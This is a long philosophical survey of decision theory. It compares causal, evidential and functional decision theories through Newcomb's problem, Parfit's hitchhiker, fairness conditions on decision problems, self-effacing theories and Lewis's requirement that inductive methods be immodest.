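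Version B resembles Gauthier's revised view. Parfit objects with a case in which the islander's disposition once saved his life. Acquiring it was still good on balance, so under version B it is rational for him to die for the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Version C avoids this result, but it no longer supports keeping a promise that one could quickly and secretly break.

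| Is it rational to ... | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay the driver after reaching home? | Yes | Yes | No |
| die for the coconut, if the disposition has never helped? | Yes | No | No |
| die for the coconut, if the disposition once saved your life? | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three implies both that the hitchhiker pays and that the islander always gives up the coconut. MacIntosh goes further and argues that Gauthier's original and revised theories both end up approving only the acts that the standard theory approves. He thinks the correct theory would make both assurances and threats rational.

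### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Another approach is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent settles on the best plan and then carries it out because she resolved to. The usual alternative is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what she will want to do later, rules out any plan she wouldn't go through with, and picks the best of the rest.

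The follower of EDT who pays $1 to avoid seeing what is in the opaque box is a sophisticated chooser. A resolute chooser with the same beliefs would keep the dollar, resolve to take only the opaque box, and do so whatever she saw in it. In the desert, a sophisticated hitchhiker knows he won't pay and can only hope the driver wrongly predicts that he will. A resolute hitchhiker decides to pay, and the driver predicts this and takes him home.

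Resolute choice requires an actual resolution, which an agent can make only if she has some warning. If she first hears about the transparent boxes when they are already in front of her, she has resolved nothing, so on McClennen's theory she should take both boxes, just as she should on CDT. Greene credits the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou with drawing attention to such cases, which Andreou calls "Newxin puzzles". They count against any theory that requires an actual commitment. An agent could instead do what she *would have* committed herself to do, which requires no warning. McClennen mentioned this possibility in a footnote but didn't develop it; that came later, with cohesive decision theory.

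Appealing to hypothetical commitments instead of actual ones gives better results but is harder to justify. An agent who actually made a resolution may have arranged other things around it or feel bound to keep it. A resolution she would have made if warned gives her neither of these reasons to follow through. The defender of hypothetical commitment can still argue that agents who act on it do better, but that is an argument for having the disposition, and the causal theorist already accepts it.

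### Rationality one moment at a time

Hedden (2015), in *Time-Slice Rationality*, defends the view that what it is rational for someone to believe or do depends only on her state of mind at the time, so no earlier plan or disposition can make a present act rational. Podgorski (2016) quotes Hedden's informal version, that for purposes of rational evaluation a person's earlier and later stages relate to each other much as different people do. Under the usual rule for belief, people should revise their old credences in light of new evidence. Hedden replaces this with a rule that a person should have the credences her present evidence supports, whatever she used to think.

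On this view, a series of rational choices can turn out badly, just as Eve's advisers can get her expelled though each advises her well. DiGiovanni, who relies on Hedden in questioning whether earlier moments have authority over later choices, applies the view to intentions. If you intend today to take one box tomorrow, that no more obliges your later self to do so than your endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. DiGiovanni accepts that everyday resolutions often work, but thinks this is because the later self has motives of her own. For instance, someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret usually wants to keep it because of her conscience.

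Defenders of updateless choice often ask why the hitchhiker, who would gladly have rigged a bomb to force himself to pay, doesn't just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, doesn't burn $5 when she meets you and the driver in the city and he demands it. You are already safe, so burning the money would achieve nothing. The comparison leaves out the prediction. If the driver had rescued you only because he expected your mother to burn the money, an updateless theorist would say that she should burn it. The example illustrates the time-slice view, but someone who rejects that view can also reject its verdict on the mother.

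If the time-slice view is correct, the argument from self-modification loses much of its force. In a game of Chicken, I may want my opponent to be timid, but that doesn't count against my own way of choosing. Likewise, on this view, a follower of CDT who wants her later self to take one box only wants another decision-maker to act in a way that suits her. Unlike an opponent, of course, her later self shares her desires. Time-slice theorists reply that this isn't enough, because the later self has different evidence.

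Others think rationality does apply to stretches of time. Podgorski argues that some norms govern mental processes, such as reasoning, as well as the states they connect. Andreou discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. One example might be a student who never finishes a thesis because, on each day, taking one more day off makes no difference.

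Norms of this kind don't automatically support Gauthier. The best sequence of events for the hitchhiker is to get a ride home and then keep the money. Gauthier answers that nobody can choose that whole sequence, because a person can't sincerely promise to pay while planning not to. He therefore needs a norm that evaluates plans an agent could sincerely adopt, and that keeps its authority after the agent has gained the benefit of adopting the plan. The time-slice theorist denies that any norm keeps its authority in this way.

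### Cooperating with one's past self

Some people sympathetic to updateless theory would stop calling such acts rational in the decision theorist's sense. On their proposal, CDT or EDT may be right about which act is best now, but people should also follow a separate norm of cooperating with their past selves. Today you make one general commitment to act, from now on, in whatever way it would have been good to have committed to. When you later pay the driver, you do so out of loyalty to your past self, who made that commitment. The proposal is meant to recommend the same acts as FDT without implying that they are the best means to the agent's ends.

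This does give a reason to someone who has made the commitment and cares about keeping it, but CDT can recognise that reason too. Greene notes that a causal theorist who expected to feel terrible about cheating the driver could rationally pay him. In that case the agent has changed what she wants, which doesn't show whether someone without such feelings should pay.

For a person who doesn't care about loyalty to her past self, the proposal only restates the demand. Cooperation between two people normally leaves each better off, or at least gives each a claim on the other. The hitchhiker who has reached home has something like this, since his earlier willingness to pay got him out of the desert and he can think of the $1,000 as his side of the bargain. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who has seen heads received nothing from her past self's policy. An agent who never considered such problems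 before facing one has no past self who made a commitment, so she has no one to cooperate with.

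## Which decision problems may count against a theory?

For any decision theory, there is a problem in which its followers would benefit from giving it up, because someone can always threaten to punish people for using it. If instability in any problem counted against a theory, every theory would fail, including the updateless and functional ones. So anyone who argues from self-modification has to say which problems count.

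In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box problem, a superintelligence will kill a mother's daughter unless the mother chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. Taking box A isn't enough, because the superintelligence can read her thoughts. If she takes it because she has worked out that this will save her daughter, she has weighed the consequences instead of following alphabetical order, and her daughter dies. A human mother might be unable to stop herself from weighing the consequences, but a machine that could edit its own code could add an exception for that one hour and choose only by comparing the labels.

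Followers of causal, evidential and functional decision theory (CDT, EDT and FDT) would all add the exception, and Yudkowsky says he would think less of any theory that recommended against it. He concludes that wanting to replace one's theory is a sign of irrationality only in a fair problem. He first defines a fair problem as one where doing worse than other agents reflects badly on an agent's rationality, which gives no independent way to recognise one. He adds that the agent must lose systematically, not through bad luck, and must foresee the loss.

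Even this isn't enough. In his version of the smoking lesion, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, though gum slightly protects against them. A follower of CDT who has the gene chews gum, knowing in advance that she will do worse than most people who avoid it. This gives her no reason to wish for a different theory, though she may wish for different genes.

### Payoffs that ignore how the agent decides

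Yudkowsky therefore puts a condition on the problem's mechanism, the steps that determine what each agent receives. A problem is decision-determined if the mechanism uses no fact about the agent, at any step, except what she chooses in the decisions she faces, including those she hasn't made yet. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism uses her choice twice, first when the predictor decides whether to fill box B and again when she picks. It never uses her genes, her name or her reasoning. The mechanism may involve chance, so the predictor can be wrong 10% of the time, as long as the error rate is the same for everyone who makes the same choice.

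A track record can't show that a problem is decision-determined. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month, so that only the choice seems to matter. Suppose also that people with a rare gene would recover from vaccine B in a day, but none of them has ever tried it. Someone who knows she has the gene should take B, even though everyone who took it before her did badly.

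Newcomb's problem in its original form also fails the test. Nozick specified in a footnote that the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent who takes only box B because of a coin toss would then do worse than one who reaches the same choice by reasoning. Yudkowsky repairs this by assuming that the agent has no coin or that the predictor can foresee how it will land.

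CDT does best in a narrower class of problems, which Yudkowsky calls action-determined, where payoffs depend only on what the agent has already done, not on what she will do. He imagines another agent, Gloria, who works out what each possible choice would earn in a decision-determined problem, including through its effect on predictors, and makes the most profitable one. Gloria does at least as well as any other agent in decision-determined problems. Action-determined problems are a special case of these, so she does no worse than CDT there.

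Greene proposes the weaker condition that a problem be theory-extensional, which means that its rewards and punishments don't essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. A problem in which a demon kills followers of CDT violates this condition. Greene compares such a case to a drug trial in which someone poisons all and only the patients who received the drug. The Alphabetical Box fails both conditions. The gum gene problem is theory-extensional but not decision-determined, because its payoffs depend on a gene. Greene can allow this problem because he compares theories by an imagined controlled experiment, in which changing someone's theory doesn't change her genes.

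### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Newcomb's problem meets both conditions, at least with Nozick's footnote removed, but many causal theorists still think it is rigged against them. One-boxers ask them why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. He agrees with Gibbard and Harper that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality richly, "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

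According to Greene, causal theorists may say that the predictor rewards a choice that is in fact irrational, but not that she rewards irrationality as such, because she fills the box when she predicts one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that she punishes two-boxers, not rational agents. They add that one can cite rewarded irrationality to explain why a theory already known to be bad sometimes does well, as choosing alphabetically does in a problem built for it. But this can't be an argument against one-boxing on its own, because whether one-boxing is irrational is the question in dispute.

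Lewis saw part of this difficulty himself. He wanted to know whether one-boxers would at least have to agree that a predictor *could* make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turned out to be. So he imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT forbids. There are three possibilities:

- **EDT forbids one-boxing.** Then one-boxers almost always find the million, so EDT recommends one-boxing.
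- **EDT forbids two-boxing.** Then two-boxers almost always find it, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
- **EDT forbids neither.** Then the predictor never leaves a million, and two-boxing is better by $1,000, so EDT forbids one-boxing.

A predictor cannot richly reward choices that are irrational by EDT's standards unless the reward comes as a surprise, because a large enough expected reward makes a choice rational by those standards. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the two sides had reached a standoff. Causal theorists can consistently deny that their poverty proves anything, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. *Richness and rationality* defends the same conclusion.

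Gibbard and Harper's transparent boxes are a harder case for the evidential theorist. They imagine a million subjects, of whom 10,000 find the million. Only 100 of these also take the visible $1,000. According to both CDT and EDT, the other 9,900 are wrong to leave it, even though everyone knew beforehand that almost all who got rich would be people who leave the $1,000. Gibbard and Harper think that leaving it is absurd, and that an argument which recommends doing so must be faulty. An evidential theorist who agrees can't keep using that argument against CDT.

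Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion that critics find absurd. He says that people could never change theories if they judged each new one by the standards of the theory they already held, so they should look at what happens to its followers instead. But there is more than one way to compare followers' outcomes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that among people who can see a million in the box, CDT's followers leave with $1,000 more than FDT's followers. FDT's followers do better only if we also count how often each group sees a full box.

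### Is it a test of acts or of theories?

Greene thinks the two sides are running different experiments. He uses a version of the problem by James Joyce, in which a psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you $1,000. On Friday he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse. Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist, who varies the treatment, keeps everything else the same, and sees what changes. The result depends on what counts as the treatment. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

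| What the experimenter varies | What she leaves alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether you accept the $1,000 | Your bank balance | Accepting makes you $1,000 richer |
| Which theory you adopt, before Friday | Whatever the theory has no effect on | A theory that says "refuse" averages $990,000, and one that says "accept" averages $11,000 |

Both results are about causes, so someone can favour one-boxing without adopting EDT. The same method gives the usual causal answer in the smoking lesion problem, because neither smoking nor following a theory that permits it affects who has the lesion.

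Greene prefers to test theories rather than acts. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all stop people getting what they want, but he finds it odd to add rationality to that list. He therefore looks for what he calls success-first theories, whose followers do well on average when they have accurate beliefs and unlimited power to think. Someone who prefers to test acts should accept, as in Satan's Apple, that rational people can end up worse off.

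Some causal theorists go further. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that one-boxers get rich because of their opportunities, not their decisions. In a case he calls Bluecomb, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and green-eyed people take both, the one-boxers will be far richer, though each of them leaves $1,000 behind. Wells supposes that Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. The one-boxers' wealth then has the same explanation as in Bluecomb. Joyce's imaginary two-boxer, Rachel, takes a similar view of her rich friend Irene. She wishes she had been Irene's type, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing her choice.

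The analogy works if the neural property is inborn, but not if people can acquire it by changing how they make decisions, since they can't acquire blue eyes that way. If they can acquire the property, the better opportunities are an effect of the theory they adopt, and Greene's experiment rightly includes them. Wells can still say that by the time the agent chooses, she has no control over what is in the box. So Newcomb's problem seems to be a fair test of theories that people could adopt before the prediction, but an unfair test of acts they perform after it. A two-boxer can say that she cares about a different test, but she can't say that Newcomb's problem singles people out for being rational.

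Yudkowsky uses Parfit's hitchhiker to answer the objection that decisions exist to bring about good effects, and that paying people for being predictable misuses decisions, much as paying them to believe that the sky is green would misuse belief. Suppose the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol and the reward is $100. The driver only wants to know whether he will make a profit, as would any selfish driver who could read faces. He has no opinion about rationality and no wish to punish it.

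### Some hard cases

**Choices in situations that never arise.** Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem lets payoffs depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. Counterfactual mugging doesn't qualify, because an agent whose coin lands tails receives money for what she would have done after heads. Timeless decision theory's failure on this problem therefore wouldn't count against it. But the definition would also exclude ordinary blackmail, in which someone known to refuse does well because of how she would answer a letter she never gets. Taken literally, it even excludes the hitchhiker problem, since a man left in the desert never has to decide whether to pay. Yudkowsky clearly wants that problem to count, at least if the driver is a perfect predictor.

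Later definitions are broader. The online reference entry *fair problem class* lets payoffs depend on an agent's "choices and policies", and a policy covers situations that never arise. None of these definitions gives a way to tell whether two situations belong to the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unfair for a mind reader to give $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because this rewards behaviour in a *different* problem. But an agent in counterfactual mugging who has just seen heads could say that what happens after tails is a different problem too. And if a coin toss decided whether people met Newcomb's predictor or the mind reader, the two encounters would be branches of a single problem, like heads and tails in counterfactual mugging.

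**Thinking time.** Suppose a predictor with a slow computer puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she can establish that the agent will take that box alone. One agent decides in a second and another thinks for an hour, and both take only box B. The predictor can follow the first agent's reasoning to the end but not the second's, so only the first gets the money. The problem isn't decision-determined, because the agents make the same decision but get different payoffs. Agent Simulates Predictor may not be decision-determined either, because how well the predictor can foresee a choice may depend on how the agent reaches it.

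Greene answers by separating theories for ideal agents, which should ignore limits on time and brainpower, from theories for real agents, which should compete under the same limits. This seems right for an agent who is just slow. It helps less when the predictor is slow, because then the better thinker is at a disadvantage, and making her ideal would only increase it. Real agents will often deal with people who can't follow all their reasoning, even if one could call such problems unfair. Similarly, Yudkowsky admits that the real-life hitchhiker's problem isn't strictly decision-determined, since some honest people blush more than others. He calls it "decision-contaminated" and argues that CDT leaves something out of the calculation if a driver can read faces even slightly better than chance.

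Greene excludes problems that involve predictions made before the agent exists, but Schwarz has a harder case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, whereas a follower of CDT with the same father stays childless and happy.

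The comparison may be unfair to FDT, because the follower of CDT benefits from a father who used a different theory. Give never existing a value of 0, a miserable life 1 and a happy one 10, and suppose fathers have children only if their theory says so:

| | Father follows FDT | Father follows the same theory as his son |
|---|---|---|
| Son follows CDT | 10 | 0 |
| Son follows FDT | 1 | 1 |

The second column treats the theories alike, but it counts people who were never born as having done badly, which Greene would not do.

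Yudkowsky and Soares describe a simpler problem with the same structure. Someone keeps a copy of a particular FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original agent is always punished, while a CDT agent may not be. The punishment depends only on how agents act, not on their theories or reasoning, yet the problem is plainly aimed at one agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of himself, but they have no general method for translating a problem from one theory to another. They acknowledge that nobody has yet defined fairness precisely.

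### Can fairness be neutral?

Causal theorists can propose a condition of their own. Wells thinks we can infer rationality from wealth only when agents have equal opportunities, meaning that their circumstances at the time of choice don't differ systematically. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is long-run wealth *creation*, not long-run wealth.

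Requiring equal opportunity isn't neutral, because it guarantees that CDT comes out best in any single choice. If everyone faces the same mixture of circumstances, an act's average payoff is its value in each circumstance weighted by how common that circumstance is, which is CDT's formula. Yudkowsky's condition is no more neutral, since Gloria by definition makes the choice with the highest payoff in decision-determined problems. He can reply that his class of problems includes all the action-determined ones and more, so Gloria loses nothing by being ready for the rest. That is a good reason to want to be like her, but a causal theorist who thinks the additional problems reward the wrong thing won't accept them as evidence about rational choice.

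There are nevertheless problems that meet everyone's conditions. In Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent must take the box, either free or for a pointless payment of $3,000. A predictor then forecasts whether she will pay, and sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it free, the light is on.
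- If it holds the bill and he expects her to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide.

She can look at the light or give him $2,000 not to see it. Let the predictor be perfect. EDT gives these values once she has looked:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

A follower of EDT would therefore pay for the box whatever she saw, and would lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays the predictor $2,000 to keep the light hidden, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box free, and gains $1,000 on average. Nobody's theory affects what is in the box, and the light depends only on a choice that everyone has to make. If the follower of EDT could bind herself to take the box free whatever she saw, she would do so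 and keep the $2,000 she otherwise pays the predictor.

CDT has a comparable problem in Satan's Apple, where Eve would bind herself to stop if she could. Every Eve receives the same offers, and her fate depends only on which slices she takes:

| Problem | Decision-determined? | Theory-extensional? | Equal opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical Box | No | No | No |
| Smoking lesion | No | Yes | No |
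| Newcomb's problem, without Nozick's footnote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satan's Apple | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A defender of CDT can still object, as Bales does, that Satan's Apple involves infinitely many choices, but she can't complain that someone has rewarded irrationality. The evidence against EDT in the Newcomb Coin Toss doesn't depend on infinitely many choices or on a definition of fairness that causal theorists would dispute.

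One can also do without a fairness condition. Schwarz suggests asking which theory an engineer should build into an agent that must earn as much as possible over its lifetime. This question favours no theory in advance, but the answer depends on where the agent will live. If it will often meet people who can predict it and want to exploit it, FDT may be the better choice. If it will live among people who punish followers of FDT, the engineer should choose a different theory.

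## Can a theory be correct if it tells you to stop following it?

An engineer could build functional decision theory (FDT) into a machine because it produces the best outcomes, and still believe that causal decision theory (CDT) is right about which choices are rational. The argument from self-modification rules out this position, because its first premise is that a correct decision theory would not recommend its own replacement. Moral philosophers have long debated a similar premise in ethics, and many reject it.

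### What makes an act right and how to choose one

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Critics object that anyone who tried to work out which act that is before every decision would do a lot of harm. Suppose a nurse in a busy emergency department has to decide whom to treat first. Calculating the likely effects of each choice takes time, so 80 of her next 100 patients survive if she does it, compared with 95 if she follows a standard checklist. Calculating like a utilitarian therefore leads to worse results by utilitarian standards.

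*Consequentialism and decision procedures* (Ord, 2005) sets out the usual reply, which is that the critics have confused a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes an act right or, in decision theory, what makes a choice rational. A decision procedure is a method people use to make choices. Utilitarianism is a criterion, and it implies that people should use whichever procedure has the best results, so the nurse should use the checklist. If the checklist sometimes leads her to the wrong patient, a utilitarian can say both that treating the other patient would have been right and that she was right to rely on the checklist.

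This point dates back at least to 1832, when the legal philosopher John Austin remarked that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to the common weal". *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?* (Littlejohn 2019) takes the remark as its motto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their outcomes, gives what seems to be the mainstream view, that a criterion can be "self-effacing without being self-refuting".

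Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, is less comfortable with this. He agrees that consequentialists should recommend a procedure dominated by rules, but he thinks it can be a problem to recommend the rules while denying that they help make acts right. Rule-consequentialism instead counts an act as right if the best set of rules permits it. Updateless decision theory similarly counts an act as rational because it belongs to the best policy.

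The nurse does badly because she is slow, and if she could calculate instantly and perfectly, she would not need the checklist. A follower of CDT who faces Newcomb's problem, by contrast, makes no mistakes but still does badly, because the predictor reacts to what the follower is like. A closer comparison is with a utilitarian who would betray a friend whenever her calculations favored it. People who know this about her won't trust her, even if her calculations are always right, so by her own criterion she might do better to become someone who never considers betrayal.

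### Parfit on theories that defeat themselves

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and persons*, worked out when this sort of thing counts against a theory. One of his main examples is the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would make his own life go best. He distinguishes several ways in which a theory can work against itself:

- **Directly self-defeating:** People who successfully follow the theory thereby cause the aims it gives them to be worse achieved.
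- **Indirectly self-defeating:** People who try to achieve those aims, or are disposed always to do so, cause them to be worse achieved.
- **Self-effacing:** The theory tells people to make themselves believe some other theory.

Parfit imagines a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She works so hard that she is often exhausted and depressed. If she lost the desire, her work would bore her, and her life would go even worse. According to the self-interest theory, she acts irrationally when she overworks, because resting would be better for her. The theory also tells her to keep the desire that makes her overwork. Parfit sees no contradiction, because the theory gives Kate a single aim, that her life go well, and both pieces of advice serve it.

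According to Adams's summary of Parfit in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (1989), the self-interest theory is indirectly self-defeating for individuals and consequentialism is probably indirectly self-defeating for groups, but neither "fails in its own terms". Common-sense morality does fail this way, because it tells parents to put their own children first. Suppose each of two parents can give either a small benefit to her own child or a larger one to the other's. If both follow common-sense morality, each child gets the small benefit and is worse off than if neither parent had followed it.

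Parfit thinks that even if the self-interest theory were fully self-effacing, this would not count against it or support the theory people ended up believing, because a useful belief can be false.

In Newcomb's problem, CDT is only indirectly self-defeating, because the agent has less money as a result of being someone who would take both boxes, not as a result of taking them. Satan's Apple is harder to classify. Eve follows CDT perfectly at every slice, and her choices together cause her expulsion, which looks like direct self-defeat. A causal theorist can answer that CDT applies to acts one at a time, and that none of Eve's acts made things worse for her. But only someone who already thinks that a theory of choice doesn't apply to the whole series can give this answer.

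### Two questions about causal decision theory

Some people sympathetic to CDT defend it in the way that utilitarians defend utilitarianism. As a criterion, CDT is the claim that a choice is rational only if it would cause the largest expected gain. As a procedure, it is an algorithm that always makes such choices. Someone can believe the criterion without using the procedure or building machines that use it. The argument against CDT then needs more steps than it first seemed to:

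1. Over a lifetime, agents who use CDT as their procedure gain less than agents who use some other procedure.
2. Agents should use whichever procedure will gain them the most.
3. So agents should not use CDT as their procedure.
4. If agents should not use the procedure that matches a criterion, that criterion is false.
5. So CDT is false as a criterion.

A causal theorist can accept steps (1) through (3). Step (4) restates, for criteria, the premise that a correct theory would not recommend its own replacement. She may find this somewhat plausible, but it conflicts with a principle she may be more confident in, that it is irrational to do what one knows will make things worse.

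On this view, the two camps also disagree less about practical matters than they appear to. They would often build the same machine:

| Situation | CDT as a criterion | FDT as a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a machine that a predictor will later examine | Build a one-boxer | Build a one-boxer |
| Designing identical machines that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, and wanting both to do well | Build cooperators | Build cooperators |
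| Designing a machine after a predictor has already forecast the design and filled the box accordingly | Build a two-boxer | Build a one-boxer |
| Being one of two identical machines that already exist, and able to rewrite only oneself | Defect | Cooperate |
| Standing in front of Newcomb's boxes | Take both | Take one |

The third row shows that the agreement is incomplete. When the prediction comes before the design, a designer's view about what makes choices rational affects what she builds.

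### Replies from defenders of functional decision theory

Some defenders of FDT respond by denying that there are two questions. They think the standards for a good decision are the same in a brain and in a machine, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. A person who builds a machine to decide for her, a machine that builds a second machine, and a person who trains herself to think differently all hand decisions over to a later reasoner. A causal theorist can agree with this, because she is distinguishing a claim about what makes choices rational from a process that produces choices, and that distinction applies even within a single brain.

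FDT's defenders also deny that they have changed the subject. They say FDT is a criterion too, since it concerns which output an agent should give, not the steps by which the agent gets there, which is why it is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic". They add that causal theorists have themselves proposed step-by-step methods for cases like the man fleeing Death, and criticise evidential decision theory (EDT) for how its followers fare in the smoking lesion problem. This seems right, so a causal theorist can't dismiss FDT as mere engineering and has to argue that it is wrong about what is rational.

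A more important reply is that CDT requires a much deeper change than utilitarianism does. The nurse still uses her criterion to judge the checklist, and would rewrite it if she found that it was killing patients. A follower of CDT has to give up CDT even as a guide to which rules to follow. If she kept it, she would consult it in front of the boxes and take both, and the predictor would foresee this. This weakens the comparison with the nurse, but not the comparison with the utilitarian whom nobody trusts, who also has to become someone who would never check whether betrayal was worthwhile. Parfit's self-effacing theories require as deep a change as CDT does.

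Defenders of FDT then ask which procedure the causal theorist is recommending. If it is son of CDT, her followers will still lose money in Retro Blackmail, and they will treat a prediction differently depending on whether it was made before or after they rewrote themselves. They will also leave a visible $1,000 behind when the boxes are transparent, although CDT was attractive because its followers never knowingly make things worse. If she is recommending FDT as a procedure, it is hard to see why CDT is still needed as a criterion.

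Son of CDT is by definition the procedure that CDT recommends installing, so the causal theorist has to choose it. Its inelegance needn't embarrass her, since the best checklist for a hospital may be inelegant too. She can also deny that FDT is more profitable. No procedure beats son of CDT when each is judged by what adopting it would cause, and FDT does better only if one counts gains that adopting it doesn't cause. Defenders of FDT respond that one should compare the average amounts that agents actually receive, because the theories disagree about how to calculate an expected amount. This makes the comparison less circular, but with transparent boxes the result still depends on which agents one includes in the average.

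Another complaint, a practical one, is that people who praise CDT and think of themselves as its followers will find it harder to make the change it recommends. It also seems odd to call two-boxing correct if a better-prepared and more disciplined version of yourself would take one box. But this is an argument about whether believing CDT is useful, and the people who make it concede that if CDT is true in some substantial sense, admitting it would be better than hiding it.

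They doubt, however, that there is such a sense. We can explain what makes a chess move or a medical treatment good by saying what it is for. If two-boxing is rational even though two-boxers end up poorer, what makes it rational? They suspect that two-boxing appeals to people because they imagine they can escape, at the last moment, whatever the predictor saw. The question is fair, but it is just as hard for anyone who says that one-boxing is rational in some sense beyond being profitable. If no criterion is correct, there is no fact for (4) to be about, and the remaining question is which procedures to adopt and build, on which the two camps mostly agree.

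### Could you trust a method that prefers its rivals?

A better argument for requiring self-recommendation comes from the theory of belief. In 1971, Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, asked how to choose an inductive method, which is a systematic way of letting evidence determine one's degrees of belief. One can use such a method to estimate anything, such as the speed of a racehorse, by weighting each possible speed by its probability. One can also use it to estimate how accurate various methods are, including the method itself. Write E(M) for the accuracy that method C leads us to expect of method M, given the evidence. Then C is immodest if:

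E(C) ≥ E(M) for every rival M

For example, suppose method C gives a 70% chance of rain. Measure a forecast's error by the square of its distance from the truth, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. By C's lights, the expected error of a forecast x is:

0.7 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x²

By C's probabilities, the expected squared error is 0.21 for C's own forecast of a 0.7 chance of rain and 0.25 for a bolder forecast of 0.9. No forecast does better than C's own, so C recommends itself. If we measured error by plain distance instead, C would recommend a rival, because its own forecast would have an expected error of 0.42 and a forecast of certain rain would have one of only 0.30.

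Lewis argues that immodesty is "a necessary condition for stable trust" in a method. Trusting a method means believing what it supports, and a method that isn't immodest supports the belief that some rival is more accurate. Anyone who wants accuracy should therefore switch, and keep switching until she reaches a method that recommends itself.

He kept to this view even when it led to trouble. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a family of methods that differ in how cautiously they generalise. Suppose there are k kinds of thing, and n of the s things observed so far belong to a particular kind. The credence that the next thing will also belong to it is:

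(n + λ/k) / (s + λ)

A higher λ means more caution. If there are two possible colours and the only raven seen so far was black, setting λ at 2 gives a credence of 2/3 that the next raven will be black, while setting it at 0 gives certainty. Lewis calculated that, by Carnap's measure of accuracy, only the method with λ = 0 is immodest when everything observed so far is of one kind. It is absurd to be certain after seeing one raven, but Lewis blamed the measure of accuracy and kept the requirement of immodesty. If the measure ignores situations that the evidence has already ruled out, all of Carnap's methods are immodest, and the requirement no longer helps to choose between them.

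Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, argues that a method that recommends a rival is incoherent as well as hard to trust. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells readers to buy only toaster X, but also tells them that *Consumer Reports* is worthless and that they should follow *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all this advice. A basic policy must therefore rank itself above its competitors. Elga denies that this is special pleading, because editors who always rate their own magazine first are only standing by their ratings of toasters and cars.

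Elga argues against the view that you should move towards the opinion of anyone who disagrees with you but is as able and well informed as you are. If such a person rejects this view, the view seems to imply that you should lose confidence in it. Elga concludes that people should adjust their opinions in this way on many subjects, but not on how to handle disagreement. In *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, Blessenohl objects that nothing justifies this exception.

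Littlejohn thinks Elga hasn't found an incoherence, because someone can be unsure whether giving ground is the right policy and still give ground, just as Austin's lover can promote the common good without thinking about it. Elga had anticipated this objection and replied that people should rely less on a method as they lose confidence in it. Bradley (2019) says in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?* that Elga's argument assumes rational people are never akratic, meaning that they never respond in one way while believing they ought to respond in another. Bradley finds this assumption plausible but rejects the argument for a different reason.

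### Why the comparison with belief is imperfect

A follower of CDT who makes herself into a one-boxer still believes that taking both boxes would be the better choice once they were in front of her. Similarly, suppose *Consumer Reports* rates toaster X the best, but *Smart Shopper*, which recommends toaster Y, is sending $1,000 to everyone it expects to follow its recommendations. *Consumer Reports* could advise its readers to become loyal followers of *Smart Shopper*, and so end up with toaster Y, without retracting its rating of toaster X.

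The same thing can happen with beliefs. Suppose a librarian will open a huge archive only to people who forecast the weather by astrology. Someone using a sensible inductive method might conclude that they should switch to astrology, because the archive would make their beliefs more accurate overall. They would still expect their original method to forecast the weather better. This doesn't violate Lewis's requirement, which is about the accuracy of methods' answers, not the effects of adopting the methods.

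CDT meets the corresponding requirement for choices. In any decision, the acts it selects have the best expected effects of those available, by CDT's own causal measure at the time. CDT recommends a rival only when holding a theory has effects apart from the acts it selects, for instance when a predictor responds to which theory the agent holds. Lewis could therefore consistently demand immodesty of inductive methods and still take both boxes.

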